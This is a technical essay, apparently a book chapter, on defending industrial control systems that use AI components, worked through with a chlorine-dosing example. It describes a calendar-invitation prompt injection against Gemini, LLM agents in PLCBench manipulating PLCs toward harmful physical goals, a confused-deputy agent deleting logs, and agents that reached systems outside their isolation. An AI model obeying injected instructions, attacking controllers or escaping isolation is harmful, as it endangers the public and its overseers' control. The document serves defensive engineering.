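The attacker hides an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation, which they can send with only the victim's email address. The victim's calendar settings determine whether the event appears before they accept it. When the victim later asks Gemini about upcoming events, the part of the assistant that handles the calendar returns the titles to the central model that plans the assistant's work. The hidden instruction is for that model to wait for an ordinary remark from the victim, such as "thanks",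 and then operate the device.

Google had tried to stop one part of the assistant from triggering another by letting only the central model start the other parts and by keeping each part's working text separate. But each part had to pass its output to the central model, and the calendar's output contained the attacker's instruction. An engineer who diagrammed only the commands between parts would have missed this path, because a list of appointments looks like plain data.

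The attacker can do only what the assistant is allowed to do, but this assistant had broad permissions. In other demonstrations, Nassi and colleagues used it to delete appointments and make a phone stream video of its owner. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) breaks the video attack into stages and notes that the hidden text can take effect whenever the user asks about events, though not reliably. One invitation therefore gives the attacker repeated chances. The invitation also stays in the calendar as evidence until someone deletes it.

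The researchers attacked only their own accounts, and their videos show that the attack can work but not how often it succeeds. They reported it to Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working, and said it had since added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected text. The demonstration is therefore evidence about Gemini in early 2025, and the same invitations may well fail today.

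### Host software and suppliers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) point out in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that neural networks usually run on general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch, under a large operating system such as Linux. These frameworks depend on many third-party libraries, and their developers did not follow the practices used for safety-critical software. A flaw in any of this code could let an attacker in, so the paper treats the whole AI side of a robot as untrustworthy.

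An intruder on the host, whether a person or an AI agent, can replace the model's output with any value and change it from minute to minute, without having to trick the model. A poisoned model, by contrast, can only do what its training prepared it for. The other programs on the machine are exposed too. If B and C ran on the same server, a flaw in C's software could give an attacker control of B, even though the graph has no arrow from C to B. The engineer should therefore treat components that share a host the same way as machines that share a credential.

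When a supplier runs A as a service, an attacker can gain similar control without any intrusion at the plant. Anyone who takes over the supplier's machines, or the plant's account on them, can send the PLC any target. Other waterworks that use the service are exposed at the same time. The plant's operators would see only the targets, and the supplier would hold most of the evidence.

One bad update sent through a supplier's update channel can reach every customer's copy of a model. Checking the update's fingerprint against the supplier's list of approved versions doesn't help if the attacker also controls that list, because the bad file will match.

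### Attacks on several models at once

The experiments so far attack one model at a time, but a car or a plant often combines several. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) presents CP-ATK, a framework for finding the best attack on the whole combination.

They describe the system as a state machine, which consists of a set of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. A self-driving car, for example, may be accelerating, keeping its lane, passing, decelerating, parking or stopped, and it uses different models in different states. The attacker wants to bring the car into some target state as soon as possible. In each state, the attacker picks an action *a* and tries to trick the models into choosing it. This works with probability *α*, which depends on the state and the action. If it fails, the car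 does what it would have done anyway. The probability that the car moves to state *s′* is therefore

*P*(*s′*) = *α* × [1 if *a* leads to *s′*, otherwise 0] + (1 − *α*) × *P*₀(*s′*),

where *P*₀(*s′*) is the probability that the car would move to *s′* without an attack. The attacker earns a reward for reaching the target state, and the reward shrinks with every step it takes. This is a Markov decision process, a standard kind of problem about choosing actions whose results are partly random, and well-known methods solve it. The solution is an attack policy, which gives the attacker's best action in every state.

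A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the whole system matters. Suppose an attacker wants to stop a car that is keeping its lane, and a failed attempt ends the attack. The car can stop by decelerating or parking.

| Route | Chance of forcing the first step | Chance of forcing a stop from there | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through decelerating | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Through parking | 50% | 80% | 40% |

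An attacker who looked only at the current state would choose decelerating, since that trick nearly always works. Parking is the better choice because the models that the car uses while parking are easier to fool into a stop. The best manipulation now thus depends on models that the car isn't using yet. (One sentence in the paper has the attacker prefer the state from which a stop is harder to force, but this contradicts its own formula and is probably a slip.)

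If the car's designers have tuned it to drive around obstacles, one fake obstacle won't stop it, and the attacker may have to fake a blockage across several lanes.

Choi and colleagues describe the framework as work in progress. They assume the attack probabilities and have not tested the resulting policies on a physical system. They also assume that the attacker knows the whole state machine and that a failed attempt changes nothing, although in practice it might cause an action that neither side intended. The main point follows from the fact that one state leads to another, so it doesn't depend on these details.

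### Accuracy, robustness and danger

Suppose the car's engineers improve the lane-keeping models so that the trick that makes the car decelerate works only 10% of the time instead of 90%. The models would get a far better robustness score, but the attacker's best chance of stopping the car would still be 40%, since the attacker was going to use the parking route anyway.

A model that is more accurate under normal conditions is not necessarily harder to mislead. In the experiment with printed signs, GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL when there was no sign, but far more when there was one. Burbano and colleagues attribute a similar gap in their other tests to GPT's better text recognition. If they are right, better text recognition makes a model easier to mislead, even though it also makes the model more useful on the road.

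An accuracy score is usually an average over ordinary inputs, while an attacker chooses the input or bypasses the model. B could stay within 2% of the true concentration in a year of tests and still report zero when someone takes over its server. A model that is easy to fool, on the other hand, may be harmless if its output cannot reach a machine or a decision without being checked. An engineer should therefore base the amount of protection on what the component can affect and who can reach it. Accuracy scores are still useful for estimating how often the component will fail without an attacker.

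### Laboratory results and confirmed attacks

In these experiments, researchers attacked equipment or accounts under their own control. There appear to be few confirmed cases of criminals using such attacks to cause physical harm. Nassi and colleagues, who argue that industry underestimates the risk, concede that the attacks have rarely occurred outside research. Attackers can also use simpler methods that don't require fooling a model, such as the password changes in the July 2026 water-sector campaign.

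The laboratory results are also weaker evidence of harm than their percentages suggest. The robot arms in the patch and ball experiments failed between 28% and 57% of their tasks without any attack, so they were already too unreliable for dangerous work. The researchers measured whether the robot completed its task, and most failures to complete a task would injure no one.

Still, the small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that AI components are safe. Until recently, few AI components had direct control over physical equipment, so attackers had little to gain. Investigators may also mistake an attack for an ordinary malfunction if someone removes the patch or sign afterwards. As more plants let AI components write to their control systems, attackers will have more opportunity and motive. For the water plant today, a stolen password for B's server or for the account with A's supplier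 is probably a more likely way in than an input designed to fool B.

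## Working out the worst effect and the time left to stop it

A stolen password and a poisoned data set are very different ways into a component, but the tank responds only to the dose it receives. An engineer can therefore work out how much harm a component could do before knowing how an attacker would reach it. The method, worst-output substitution, has three steps:

1. Replace the component with an adversary who can send any output that the receiving interface accepts, at the worst moment, for as long as nobody notices.
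2. Find the worst physical result.
3. Calculate how long the process takes to become hazardous.

The first step depends on what the interface accepts, not on what the model usually produces. If the PLC accepts any number, the adversary can send 0 or 10, even if A has sent targets close to 1.0 mg/L for years. Physical limits still cap the effect. A target of 500 does no more than a target of 10, because the pump can't add more than 10 mg/L.

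Koelemij, a consultant with a long career in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) that the risk comes from an AI system's authority, not from its capability alone. He would first ask what the system can change and how short the path is from its decision to a physical consequence. Neither answer depends on the quality of the model. He also warns about slow attacks, in which set-points move by small amounts that each look plausible but together use up the plant's safety margin. An engineer should therefore consider both the fastest harmful output and the one that operators are least likely to notice.

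The worst moment for something to go wrong depends on the state of the process. *Evaluating Cascading Impact of Attacks on Resilience of Industrial Control Systems* (2019) examined an attack that shut off the water entering a treatment system. How long each stage took to reach an unacceptable state depended on the system's condition when the attack began, and stages further downstream took longer.

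### Process safety time

*Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, uses the definition in the international standard IEC 61508. Process safety time is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event it would cause if the safety function did not act. EEMUA adds that the safety system should respond fast enough even under worst-case conditions.

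A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, whether or not it does. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* explains that actual harm also depends on whether people are exposed and whether they can escape. For the water plant, the time left to act therefore ends when the water at the outlet crosses a limit, even if nobody drinks it for another hour.

The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a trade magazine for refineries, divides this time into the time the process takes to reach the trip point, where the shutdown system acts, and the time left after that. The shutdown system can use only the second part.

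*Critical-time metric for risk analysis against sharp input anomalies* (Perodou, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) formalises the whole method. It defines a set of safe states, lets an adversary apply any input the equipment allows, and computes how long the system is certain to stay safe. The algorithm is designed to err on the safe side by slightly underestimating this time.

In a test of this method on a model of four connected tanks fed by two pumps, one valve setting kept the system safe for 14 seconds after the pumps lost their signal, but for only 6 seconds after they went to full power. An engineer who checked only the loss of signal would have expected more than twice the time available. Changing the valve settings moved the worst-case time between 4 and 12 seconds, so a plant can sometimes gain time by changing its process instead of adding a defence.

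In all 25 valve settings that Perodou and colleagues report, the worst-case time equals the shorter of the times for the two extremes. This isn't true of every system. For example, an adversary can make a crane's load swing further by pushing it back and forth in rhythm than by pushing it steadily in one direction.

### The tank under full dose and zero dose

For the chlorine tank, checking a constant full dose and a constant zero dose is enough. Adding more chlorine at any moment raises the concentration at every later moment, so no other pattern of doses can reach the upper limit sooner than the full dose or the lower limit sooner than the zero dose.

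If the tank starts at *C*₀ and the pump adds a constant *u*, the solution of the balance equation is

*C*(*t*) = *u* + (*C*₀ − *u*)e^(−*t*/4),

with *t* in hours. Solving for the time at which the concentration reaches a limit *L* gives

*t* = 4 ln[(*u* − *C*₀) / (*u* − *L*)].

If an adversary replaces A, the worst high target makes the PLC run the pump at 10 mg/L. The outlet concentration then rises from the normal 1.0 mg/L to 4.0 mg/L in 4 ln(9/6) = 1.62 hours, or 97 minutes. The worst low target stops the pump, and the concentration falls from 1.0 mg/L to 0.2 mg/L in 4 ln 5 = 6.4 hours. These are the shortest possible times because they assume the PLC moves the pump to its extreme at once.

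The limits only mark the start of the hazard. If nobody notices the full dose for 12 hours, the outlet reaches about 9.6 mg/L.

The starting level makes a large difference:

| Dose (mg/L) | Starting level (mg/L) | Limit crossed (mg/L) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 97 minutes |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 37 minutes |
| 10 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 minutes |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.4 hours |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.7 hours |

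An adversary who controls A can create a bad starting level by setting a target of 3.9 and waiting. The attack still takes at least 97 minutes from the first wrong target. But if the plant's only alarm is at 4.0, every reading looks acceptable until the last four minutes.

### The same tank with a false measurement

Now suppose that B is replaced instead, A's target stays at 1.0 mg/L, and B reports one-fifth of the true value. The PLC then drives the tank towards 5.0 mg/L, and the display shows a normal 1.0 when the tank reaches that level.

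The time to cross 4.0 depends on how the PLC is tuned. If it runs the pump at full dose, the crossing again takes 97 minutes. If it immediately sets the dose to 5.0 and holds it there, the crossing takes 4 ln 4 = 5.5 hours.

The display is also misleading in the meantime. It drops to 0.2 when the false estimates begin and has risen only to 0.8 by the time the true level passes 4.0. An operator who notices the drop would conclude that the water has too little chlorine and might increase the dose by hand. An adversary could avoid the sudden drop by lowering the estimate gradually, which would keep the display close to 1.0.

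Limiting A's target does not prevent any of this, because the target stays at 1.0 throughout. If B outputs a value that is far too high, the PLC stops the pump and chlorine at the outlet falls below 0.2 after 6.4 hours, while the display still shows plenty.

### Noticing in time

An alarm during the process safety time does not guarantee that operators can still prevent the hazard. In *RISK*, Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026) built a tool that searches for attacks in which the alarm works and the operators respond correctly but too late. They ran it on a miniature factory and on simulated chemical and water plants with real controllers.

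In one example, a water tank is full at a level of 100 and has an alarm at 90. The level rises so quickly that it reaches 96 before anyone starts the recovery procedure. The inlet valve then takes about 3 seconds to close while the level rises by 1.5 per second, so it passes 100 and the tank overflows.

In 392 (76%) of the 517 attack scenarios the tool generated and tested, the system could no longer recover when the alarm came. In 170 of those, attempting to recover caused a second problem. At the chemical plant, for example, venting gas from an overheating reactor can overload the equipment that makes the gas harmless. Abbas and colleagues also tried two published attack detectors. Recovery was already impossible for 72% of the attacks caught by one detector and 80% of those caught by the other.

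The tool searches for unrecoverable attacks, so the 76% doesn't describe attacks in general. Only 7% and 8% of the attacks from two other generators were unrecoverable. The test plants also had no independent shutdown systems, which might have prevented some of the damage. Earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment can move and extra recovery steps cut the unrecoverable share from 76% to 21%.

Errors are easier to correct in the chlorine tank, because the concentration starts to fall as soon as the pump stops. But if an operator notices a full dose only after 90 minutes, the outlet is already at 3.8 mg/L and 7 minutes remain. An independent trip could stop the pump much sooner if its threshold leaves enough margin.

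### Turning access into a lasting effect

Worst-output substitution assumes an adversary who knows which output does the most harm. Identifying that output used to require an expert in the particular plant. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent with network access to a PLC could identify it alone. The AI here is the attacker rather than the component under attack.

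Researchers connected four real commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs), from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi and running their normal software, to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a heated mixing tank and a set of four linked tanks. Each agent received the PLC's address, a description of the process and a harmful physical goal, such as keeping the tank above 85% full. It did not receive the controller's program, its communication protocol or a list of what its stored values meant. It had 100 actions and one hour to achieve the goal.

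Five language models each made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, 240 in total. An attempt counted as a success only if a separate record of the simulated process showed that the whole goal held for 30 continuous seconds.

| Model | Successes out of 48 |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |

In total, 75 attempts (31%) succeeded. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations, but it succeeded in all three attempts with only nine of them.

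Most of the failures came early. In 98 attempts, the agent never read valid data from the PLC, mainly on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. Zhou and colleagues think unfamiliar protocols slow an agent down but are not a lasting defence, and GPT 5.5's results support this view.

In another 62 attempts, the agent changed a value that the control loop really used, but still failed to hold the goal for 30 seconds. A PLC can accept a new value without any lasting physical effect for several reasons:

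- The control program may overwrite the value on its next cycle, a fraction of a second later.
- The controller may measure the disturbance and correct it.
- A protective function may take over. The heater's goal was to stay above 130°C, but a trip at 135°C forced cooling, so the agent had only a narrow band to aim for.
- The goal may need several quantities to be right at once. With the four linked tanks, one level had to be very high while another stayed in a middle range, and only 11 of the 33 attempts that got as far as a relevant change succeeded.

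This helps to explain why A and B are such effective places to attack the water plant. The tank smooths out brief errors, so an attacker needs an effect that lasts well over an hour. If the attacker changed the pump's dose directly, the PLC would recalculate it on the next cycle. A false target or a false measurement lasts because the PLC then adjusts the dose to produce the wrong concentration.

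The experiment also exposed gaps in the protective functions. The single tank's protection acted at a level of 90%, and 25 of the 34 attempts that made a relevant change kept the level above 85% for the full 30 seconds. In step 2 of the method, an engineer should therefore look for harmful states just inside a trip threshold, and for harmful combinations of values that look acceptable individually.

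In a comparison on two of the PLCs and three of the processes, giving the agents more detailed process data raised the share of their relevant changes that led to success from 44% to 64%. Read-only data, such as the data the water plant exports for D, can therefore help an attacker who has write access elsewhere.

The 31% that Zhou and colleagues report shows that an attacker no longer always needs to know the plant in advance. It does not estimate how often such an attack would succeed at a working plant, because their experiment simulated the physical processes, deliberately left the controllers open to changes, had no operators present to intervene and did not measure equipment damage.

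### Why the method needs no probabilities

Risk assessments usually combine how bad an event would be with how likely it is. An engineer can estimate the likelihood of a sensor fault from maintenance records, but few comparable records exist for attacks, and those go out of date when attackers find a new flaw or change their aims.

Worst-output substitution avoids the problem because its result is conditional. If someone controls A, the town has 97 minutes. That number follows from the tank's volume, the flow and the pump's capacity, none of which changes when someone publishes a new vulnerability.

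One objection to planning for the worst case is that it may almost never happen. *PLCBench* gives this some support, since more than two-thirds of the attempts failed. So does *An Integrated Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment Framework for Worst-Case Attacks* (2023), which modelled attackers with different amounts of time and resources. Attackers with little time could not reach the controllers, however great their resources, and the system failed about as often as it did without an attack. An engineer who assumes that every component is hostile might spend the whole budget on a remote possibility while an ordinary sensor drifts every month.

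Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) to protect utilities from sabotage (Oberhaus, 2025, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*). According to the laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering*, a skilled and determined attacker "can and will" get into a targeted network. The analysts accept this and rank the possible events by how much damage they would do. Only the worst events go on to the later, more expensive phases, so analysts can assume that attacks will succeed without the utility having to pay to protect everything.

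I find this convincing for deciding what to examine first, but it can't settle how much to spend.

A moderate fault that happens every year may do more total harm than a disaster that never happens. Likelihood is still useful after the ranking for choosing between components with similar consequences and deciding how much to spend on ordinary faults.

### Ranking the four components

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes how to score the events. The analysts assume the attacker already has access and passwords, understands the equipment and has plenty of resources. They score each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria, multiply each score by a weight, and divide the total by the highest possible total.

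Their worked example is a real accident in which a power plant lost its control system and a steam turbine ran without oil. Repairs and lost income came to $42 million.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Breadth of the attack | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
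| Total | | | 38 of 70 (54%) |

A weighted total can hide the most serious harm. With these weights, an event that killed people but scored zero on everything else would get 10 points out of 70, or 14%. Freeman and colleagues encourage organisations to change the weights, but raising the safety weight to 3, the top of their usual range, would increase the event's score only to 20%.

For the water plant, it is safer to rank components by severity first and use the other criteria to separate those that are equally severe. Speed is the process safety time. Reversibility is how easily the plant can return to normal, although it cannot recall water that has already left. The number of sites corresponds to Freeman and colleagues' "attack breadth", which is high when many places use the same technology and repair crews cannot reach them all at once.

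| Rank | Component | Severity | Speed | Reversibility | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Far too much chlorine, or too little | 97 minutes at the fastest | Poor: operators can't see the true level without a separate measurement | One |
| 2 | A | Same as B | 97 minutes at the fastest | Better: the display still shows the true level | Every waterworks that uses the service |
| 3 | C | Same as B, if someone loads harmful control logic | 97 minutes after loading | Poor: the logic stays until someone finds it | One, unless other plants use the same assistant |
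| 4 | D | Too little chlorine, if a neglected pump fails | Weeks or months, then 6.4 hours | Good once staff repair the pump | One |

A and B tie on severity and speed, and B comes first because its errors also hide the problem. A national regulator would probably put A first, since one intrusion at A's supplier could affect many towns on the same day. C comes third because a person has to load its drafts, but it would move up if that person approved them without reading them. D ranks low on the assumption that its server shares no passwords with the control system, and would otherwise belong with A and B.

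## Where to draw trust boundaries

How much harm A, B, C or D can do depends mostly on what separates it from the PLC.

### Zones, conduits and the integrity rule

The usual terms come from IEC 62443, a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with agencies from six other countries, published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which recommends zones and conduits as a way to draw clear trust boundaries.

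Zones do not have to follow the Purdue levels. The PLC and a separate device that can stop the pump would both sit close to the process, but they belong in different zones.

Trust boundaries follow an integrity rule that a part of the system whose errors have serious consequences does not act on data from a less trusted part until something has checked that data. Kenneth Biba formalised rules of this kind for secure computers in the 1970s. Secrecy rules work in the opposite direction, by stopping data from moving from a guarded place to an open one. The waterworks could publish its chlorine readings on a website without breaking the integrity rule, but it could not let the website set the dose.

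Three levels of trust are enough for the water plant. The PLC, the pump and any separate shutdown device need high trust. The plant's own servers and displays have medium trust, and everything outside the plant, including suppliers, has low trust.

On the graph of influence paths, every arrow from a lower trust level to a higher one needs a check. If all the AI components are outside the high-trust zones, every path from them to the pump must enter one of those zones. The arrows entering the zones then form a cut set for the pump, and the engineer can concentrate the checks there. An AI component inside the PLC's zone could reach the pump without crossing any boundary, which is a good reason to keep learned models out of that zone. Some modern PLCs run small models, and the boundary then has to pass through the PLC's software, where it is much harder to enforce.

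### What goes inside the boundary with the model

An output deserves no more trust than the least trusted thing that can change it. Writing *T* for the level of trust,

*T*(output) = min[*T*(model and training data), *T*(inputs), *T*(host), *T*(tools), *T*(credentials)].

Suppose the engineers verify B's model file every day and keep its server in a locked room, but B takes its flow readings from a database that any office computer can change. B's estimate is then only as trustworthy as the office network, because someone can falsify it by editing the flow readings without touching the model.

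The boundary therefore has to enclose the model and everything else in the formula. Because the formula takes a minimum, better protection for B's model file would not make B's estimate more trustworthy until somebody fixed the database.

### AI on exported data

The safest arrangement is to keep the AI outside the plant and send it copies of the data. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners encourage "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the plant's network. In the design NCSC describes, the plant copies its historian to a second one in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a separate network segment between the plant and everything outside. Office systems then query the copy.

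With this arrangement, an intruder who takes over the model can corrupt its advice but can't send anything to a controller. The plant also keeps running if the model fails.

Firewall rules can make the transfer one-way, but a mistake in the settings can undo them. A data diode uses hardware that passes data in only one direction, so no change of settings can reopen the return path. NCSC points out that a diode guarantees only the direction. A diode that brings data into a plant passes harmful data as readily as good data. NCSC also advises against installing two diodes, one in each direction, with ordinary software behind them to process untrusted content. This setup restores most of the two-way connection the plant wanted to avoid.

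NCSC wants every connection to start from inside the plant, so that no port at the plant's edge has to accept connections from outside. This is sensible, but it is easy to mistake for one-way transfer, which is a stronger measure. Data can flow both ways once a connection is open. If a computer at the waterworks contacts A's cloud service every minute to fetch the current target, the service is still sending commands into the plant.

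Exporting data also has drawbacks. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams, logic diagrams and similar engineering records stay useful to attackers for years, and that a model trained on measurements may retain them long after the plant would have discarded them. In the *PLCBench* experiment, detailed process data made the attacking agents more successful. An external model also can't respond quickly to a change in the plant, and a data diode doesn't block advice that a person brings back from the model.

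### AI inside the plant with read access

A model that runs inside the plant keeps its data on site, can respond faster, and can continue to work when the internet connection fails. The December guidance suggests asking vendors whether their product can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

The main drawback is that an intruder can use the model's host to get onto the plant's network. From there, the intruder can map the network, steal passwords and move to other machines (lateral movement). The host also needs software updates, which create a new route into the plant even if the model never sends a command.

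Read-only access can be difficult to enforce because many older industrial protocols use the same unauthenticated connection to read a value and to change it. The plant then needs a firewall that inspects each message and blocks write commands. If the messages are encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt them first. NCSC cautions that such a firewall is in a position of great trust, since anyone who takes it over can read and alter the traffic.

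"Read access" also describes only a component's network permissions, so B could be limited to reading sensors and still control the dose through its estimate. Before treating a component as read-only, an engineer should confirm that no controller reads its output.

### AI with write access

Write access can be useful. An optimiser that adjusts the dose as demand changes saves more chlorine if it doesn't have to wait for someone to approve each target, and a self-driving vehicle couldn't work if a person had to approve every turn of the wheel.

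Official advice is against A for most plants. The December guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of OT when no human is in the loop. NCSC says that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over OT equipment. A is a cloud analytics service that sets a target, so it conflicts with this advice however well its supplier protects it. But NCSC presents its principles as goals, not minimum requirements. A plant that still wants A should record why it needs the connection, what a compromise could do, and which senior person is responsible for the risk.

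The plant can also make A's permission very narrow. Controllers store values under names called tags, and CISA's April 2026 guidance on zero trust suggests setting read and write permissions for individual tags. A could then change the chlorine target but not the pump's mode, the alarm thresholds or the control program. This prevents many attacks, but A could still push chlorine at the outlet past 4.0 mg/L in 97 minutes by changing the target alone.

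### Separate accounts and separate hardware

A boundary between two networks gives little protection if the same password works on both sides. CISA describes how intruders such as those behind Volt Typhoon, a campaign against US infrastructure, steal credentials from Active Directory, Microsoft's account management system. If the office (IT) and the plant (OT) share such a system, intruders can use the stolen credentials to move from one to the other. CISA therefore advises against any direct link between IT and OT account systems.

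Each AI component also needs its own account. If B and C shared one, B would have C's permissions, and the logs wouldn't show which of them had changed a value.

Components on the same computer raise a similar problem. Adding a second computer can be impractical in a drone or a small robot, where weight and power are limited. Nesti and colleagues instead divide a single chip with a hypervisor, software that runs several isolated virtual machines on the same hardware. The neural network runs under Linux in one partition. Sensing, actuation and the safety functions run in the other, so the network's commands can reach the motors only through that second partition. The hypervisor also reserves memory capacity for each partition, because a busy neural network could otherwise slow down the safety functions.

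The partitions still share a chip and a power supply, and a flaw in the hypervisor could expose both partitions. Nesti and colleagues note that hypervisors of this type contain relatively little code, which leaves fewer places for such a flaw. Three of the seven researchers work for the company that makes the hypervisor they used, so they have an interest in its success. A waterworks has room for another computer, and separate machines are easier to verify than partitions on one machine.

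### Cutting a connection while the plant keeps running

A plant should be able to disconnect from a supplier as soon as that supplier reports an intrusion. NCSC advises designing critical systems to run without external services and testing the isolation plan regularly.

A plant's existing boundaries determine how selectively it can disconnect. If everything is on one undivided network, the plant may have to cut every external link. With separate conduits, the waterworks could cut off A's supplier and leave other services running. If D's data leaves through a diode, that export can continue even when the plant has cut everything else, because nothing can come back through the diode.

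CISA warns that suddenly isolating OT systems may disrupt a critical process, so operators and security staff should agree beforehand which functions can continue and for how long. Some dependencies are easy to miss. For example, if operators log in to their displays through a cloud service, cutting the internet connection could lock them out.

A short test can miss a serious fault. Suppose the PLC wrongly treats the loss of A as a target of zero and stops the pump. After ten minutes, the chlorine at the outlet has fallen only from 1.0 mg/L to e^(−1/24) = 0.96 mg/L, which looks normal. It won't reach the lower limit for more than another six hours. The test should therefore last several hours or include a check of the pump itself.

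### Language-model agents

The inputs to A, B and D are mostly numbers from known sources. C reads text, and the text may come from anywhere.

A language model bases each answer on its context, all the text it is currently working from. Once C has read a supplier's manual, a hidden instruction in that manual could affect any later answer, even one on a different subject. The operator can't tell from the answer whether this has happened. So by the minimum rule, a single untrusted document lowers the trust level of everything C produces afterwards, even if the operator's requests are entirely trustworthy. Biba described this kind of policy, called the low-water mark, in which a program's level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read.

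Starting a new session without the manual restores C's level only if C doesn't carry anything over. A summary that C wrote after reading the manual has the same low level as the manual, and so do any notes C has saved in long-term memory.

Least privilege normally means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. This isn't strict enough for C, because one task might require it both to read a supplier's manual and to change the control program. C's permissions should instead be limited according to the least trusted text it might read. In the water plant, C should therefore have no write access to anything that can affect the pump.

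If a job needs both, the plant can split it between an agent that reads outside documents but has no tools and an agent that has tools but never sees the documents. This fails if the first agent can send free text to the second, which is how the calendar invitations reached Gemini's central model. A number or a choice from a fixed list is safer to pass on because it has no room for an instruction.

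ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the most detailed official advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Their more specific recommendations include the following:

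- Every agent has its own identity and keys, and other systems refuse any agent that is missing from a trusted register.
- A central service checks the agent's permissions at each request, not only when the agent starts.
- High-impact actions require credentials that the agent receives only when it needs them.
- An agent can't increase its own privileges or write to the logs that record its actions.
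- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and the agent has no say in this.

The guidance also explains the "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. In one fictional example, an agent installs security updates, and an employee asks it to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The employee isn't allowed to delete the logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. To prevent this in the water plant, the system would have to check the requester's permissions as well as C's.

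Engineers should rely first on permissions that other software enforces, because these don't depend on the model's judgement. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents consider how trustworthy their data sources are when making decisions. This is a weaker safeguard than it looks because it depends on the model recognising bad text, which is the ability that prompt injection defeats.

The guidance mainly concerns office IT and refers readers to the December guidance for OT. If agents in an office should be given only low-risk tasks, then drafting control logic, as C does, is clearly too much for an agent in a waterworks. Summarising alarms is probably too much as well, unless operators also see the full list. In a follow-up that July, ASD (2026) attributed many of the dangers to the combination of autonomy, tool access and operational privileges. Removing any one of the three from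 C would therefore make it considerably safer.

In several cases in 2026, AI agents reached outside systems even though their developers believed the agents were isolated. A plant should therefore test an agent's isolation before relying on it.

### Zero trust and old equipment

A zero-trust system evaluates each request by who is making it, the circumstances and the risk, even when the request comes from a device already inside the network. Many networks trust such devices automatically, but the designers of a zero-trust system assume that an intruder has already got in.

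In April 2026, CISA and four other parts of the US government examined how well this suits OT. They concluded that a blanket application of office methods is "neither reasonable nor feasible", largely because of old equipment. Most OT networks have no authentication or encryption, so a PLC may execute any correctly formed command from any machine that can reach it. Many controllers can't run security software, and installing it may breach the warranty. Operators also need emergency access that a failed login can't block.

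The usual solution is to put newer equipment around the old. Remote users can connect through a jump host, a well-protected computer that checks their identity before letting them continue. A gateway can carry an old protocol inside an encrypted connection. If a plant must choose, CISA considers proving who sent a message more important than keeping it secret. Digital signatures are also generally safer for operations than full encryption, because the messages remain readable and an expired certificate need not stop the traffic. Putting authentication first also makes sense for A, since a stranger who reads the chlorine target does much less harm than one who sets it.

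NCSC says organisations should treat obsolete products as untrusted and not use them to enforce security. The PLC needs a high level of trust because it runs the pump, but it is twenty years old and warrants very little. IEC 62443 allows for this by distinguishing the security level a zone needs from the level it achieves. A newer device in front of the PLC can narrow the gap, but NCSC regards such measures as temporary and wants organisations to set a date for replacing the old equipment.

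NIST is revising SP 800-82, its guide to OT security. The *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) lists AI, machine learning and zero trust among the subjects on which NIST might add or expand guidance. Although the page is labelled "initial preliminary draft", in May 2026 it offered only questions for the public and no draft text, so it gave no advice on where to put an AI component.

### The boundaries for A to D

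The table applies these rules to the water plant.

| Component | Where it runs | Trust | What may enter the PLC's zone | What the boundary prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supplier's cloud | Low | The chlorine target, through a gateway in the DMZ | Changing any other value, or contacting the PLC directly |
| B | Its own server in the plant | Medium | The chlorine estimate | Changing values in the PLC, or sharing a host or account with C |
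| C | Another server in the plant | Medium, then low once it reads an outside document | Nothing directly; a person collects its drafts | Logging in to the PLC or the computer that programs it, or altering the alarm records |
| D | Outside the plant | Low | Nothing; its data leaves through a diode | Sending anything back over the network |

D is the easiest to place because it works just as well on exported data. The diode protects the PLC but not the decisions of the maintenance staff, who still receive D's predictions.

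B is the hardest to place because it has to be close to the process and the PLC uses its estimate continuously. Putting B in the same zone as the PLC would mean giving B's server, inputs and training records the same protection as the PLC. With B outside, the PLC needs an independent check on the estimate, which is likely to be cheaper.

The separate device that can stop the pump gets its own zone. It has no network connection to any of the four components and doesn't use their accounts.

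### A harmful command on a permitted route

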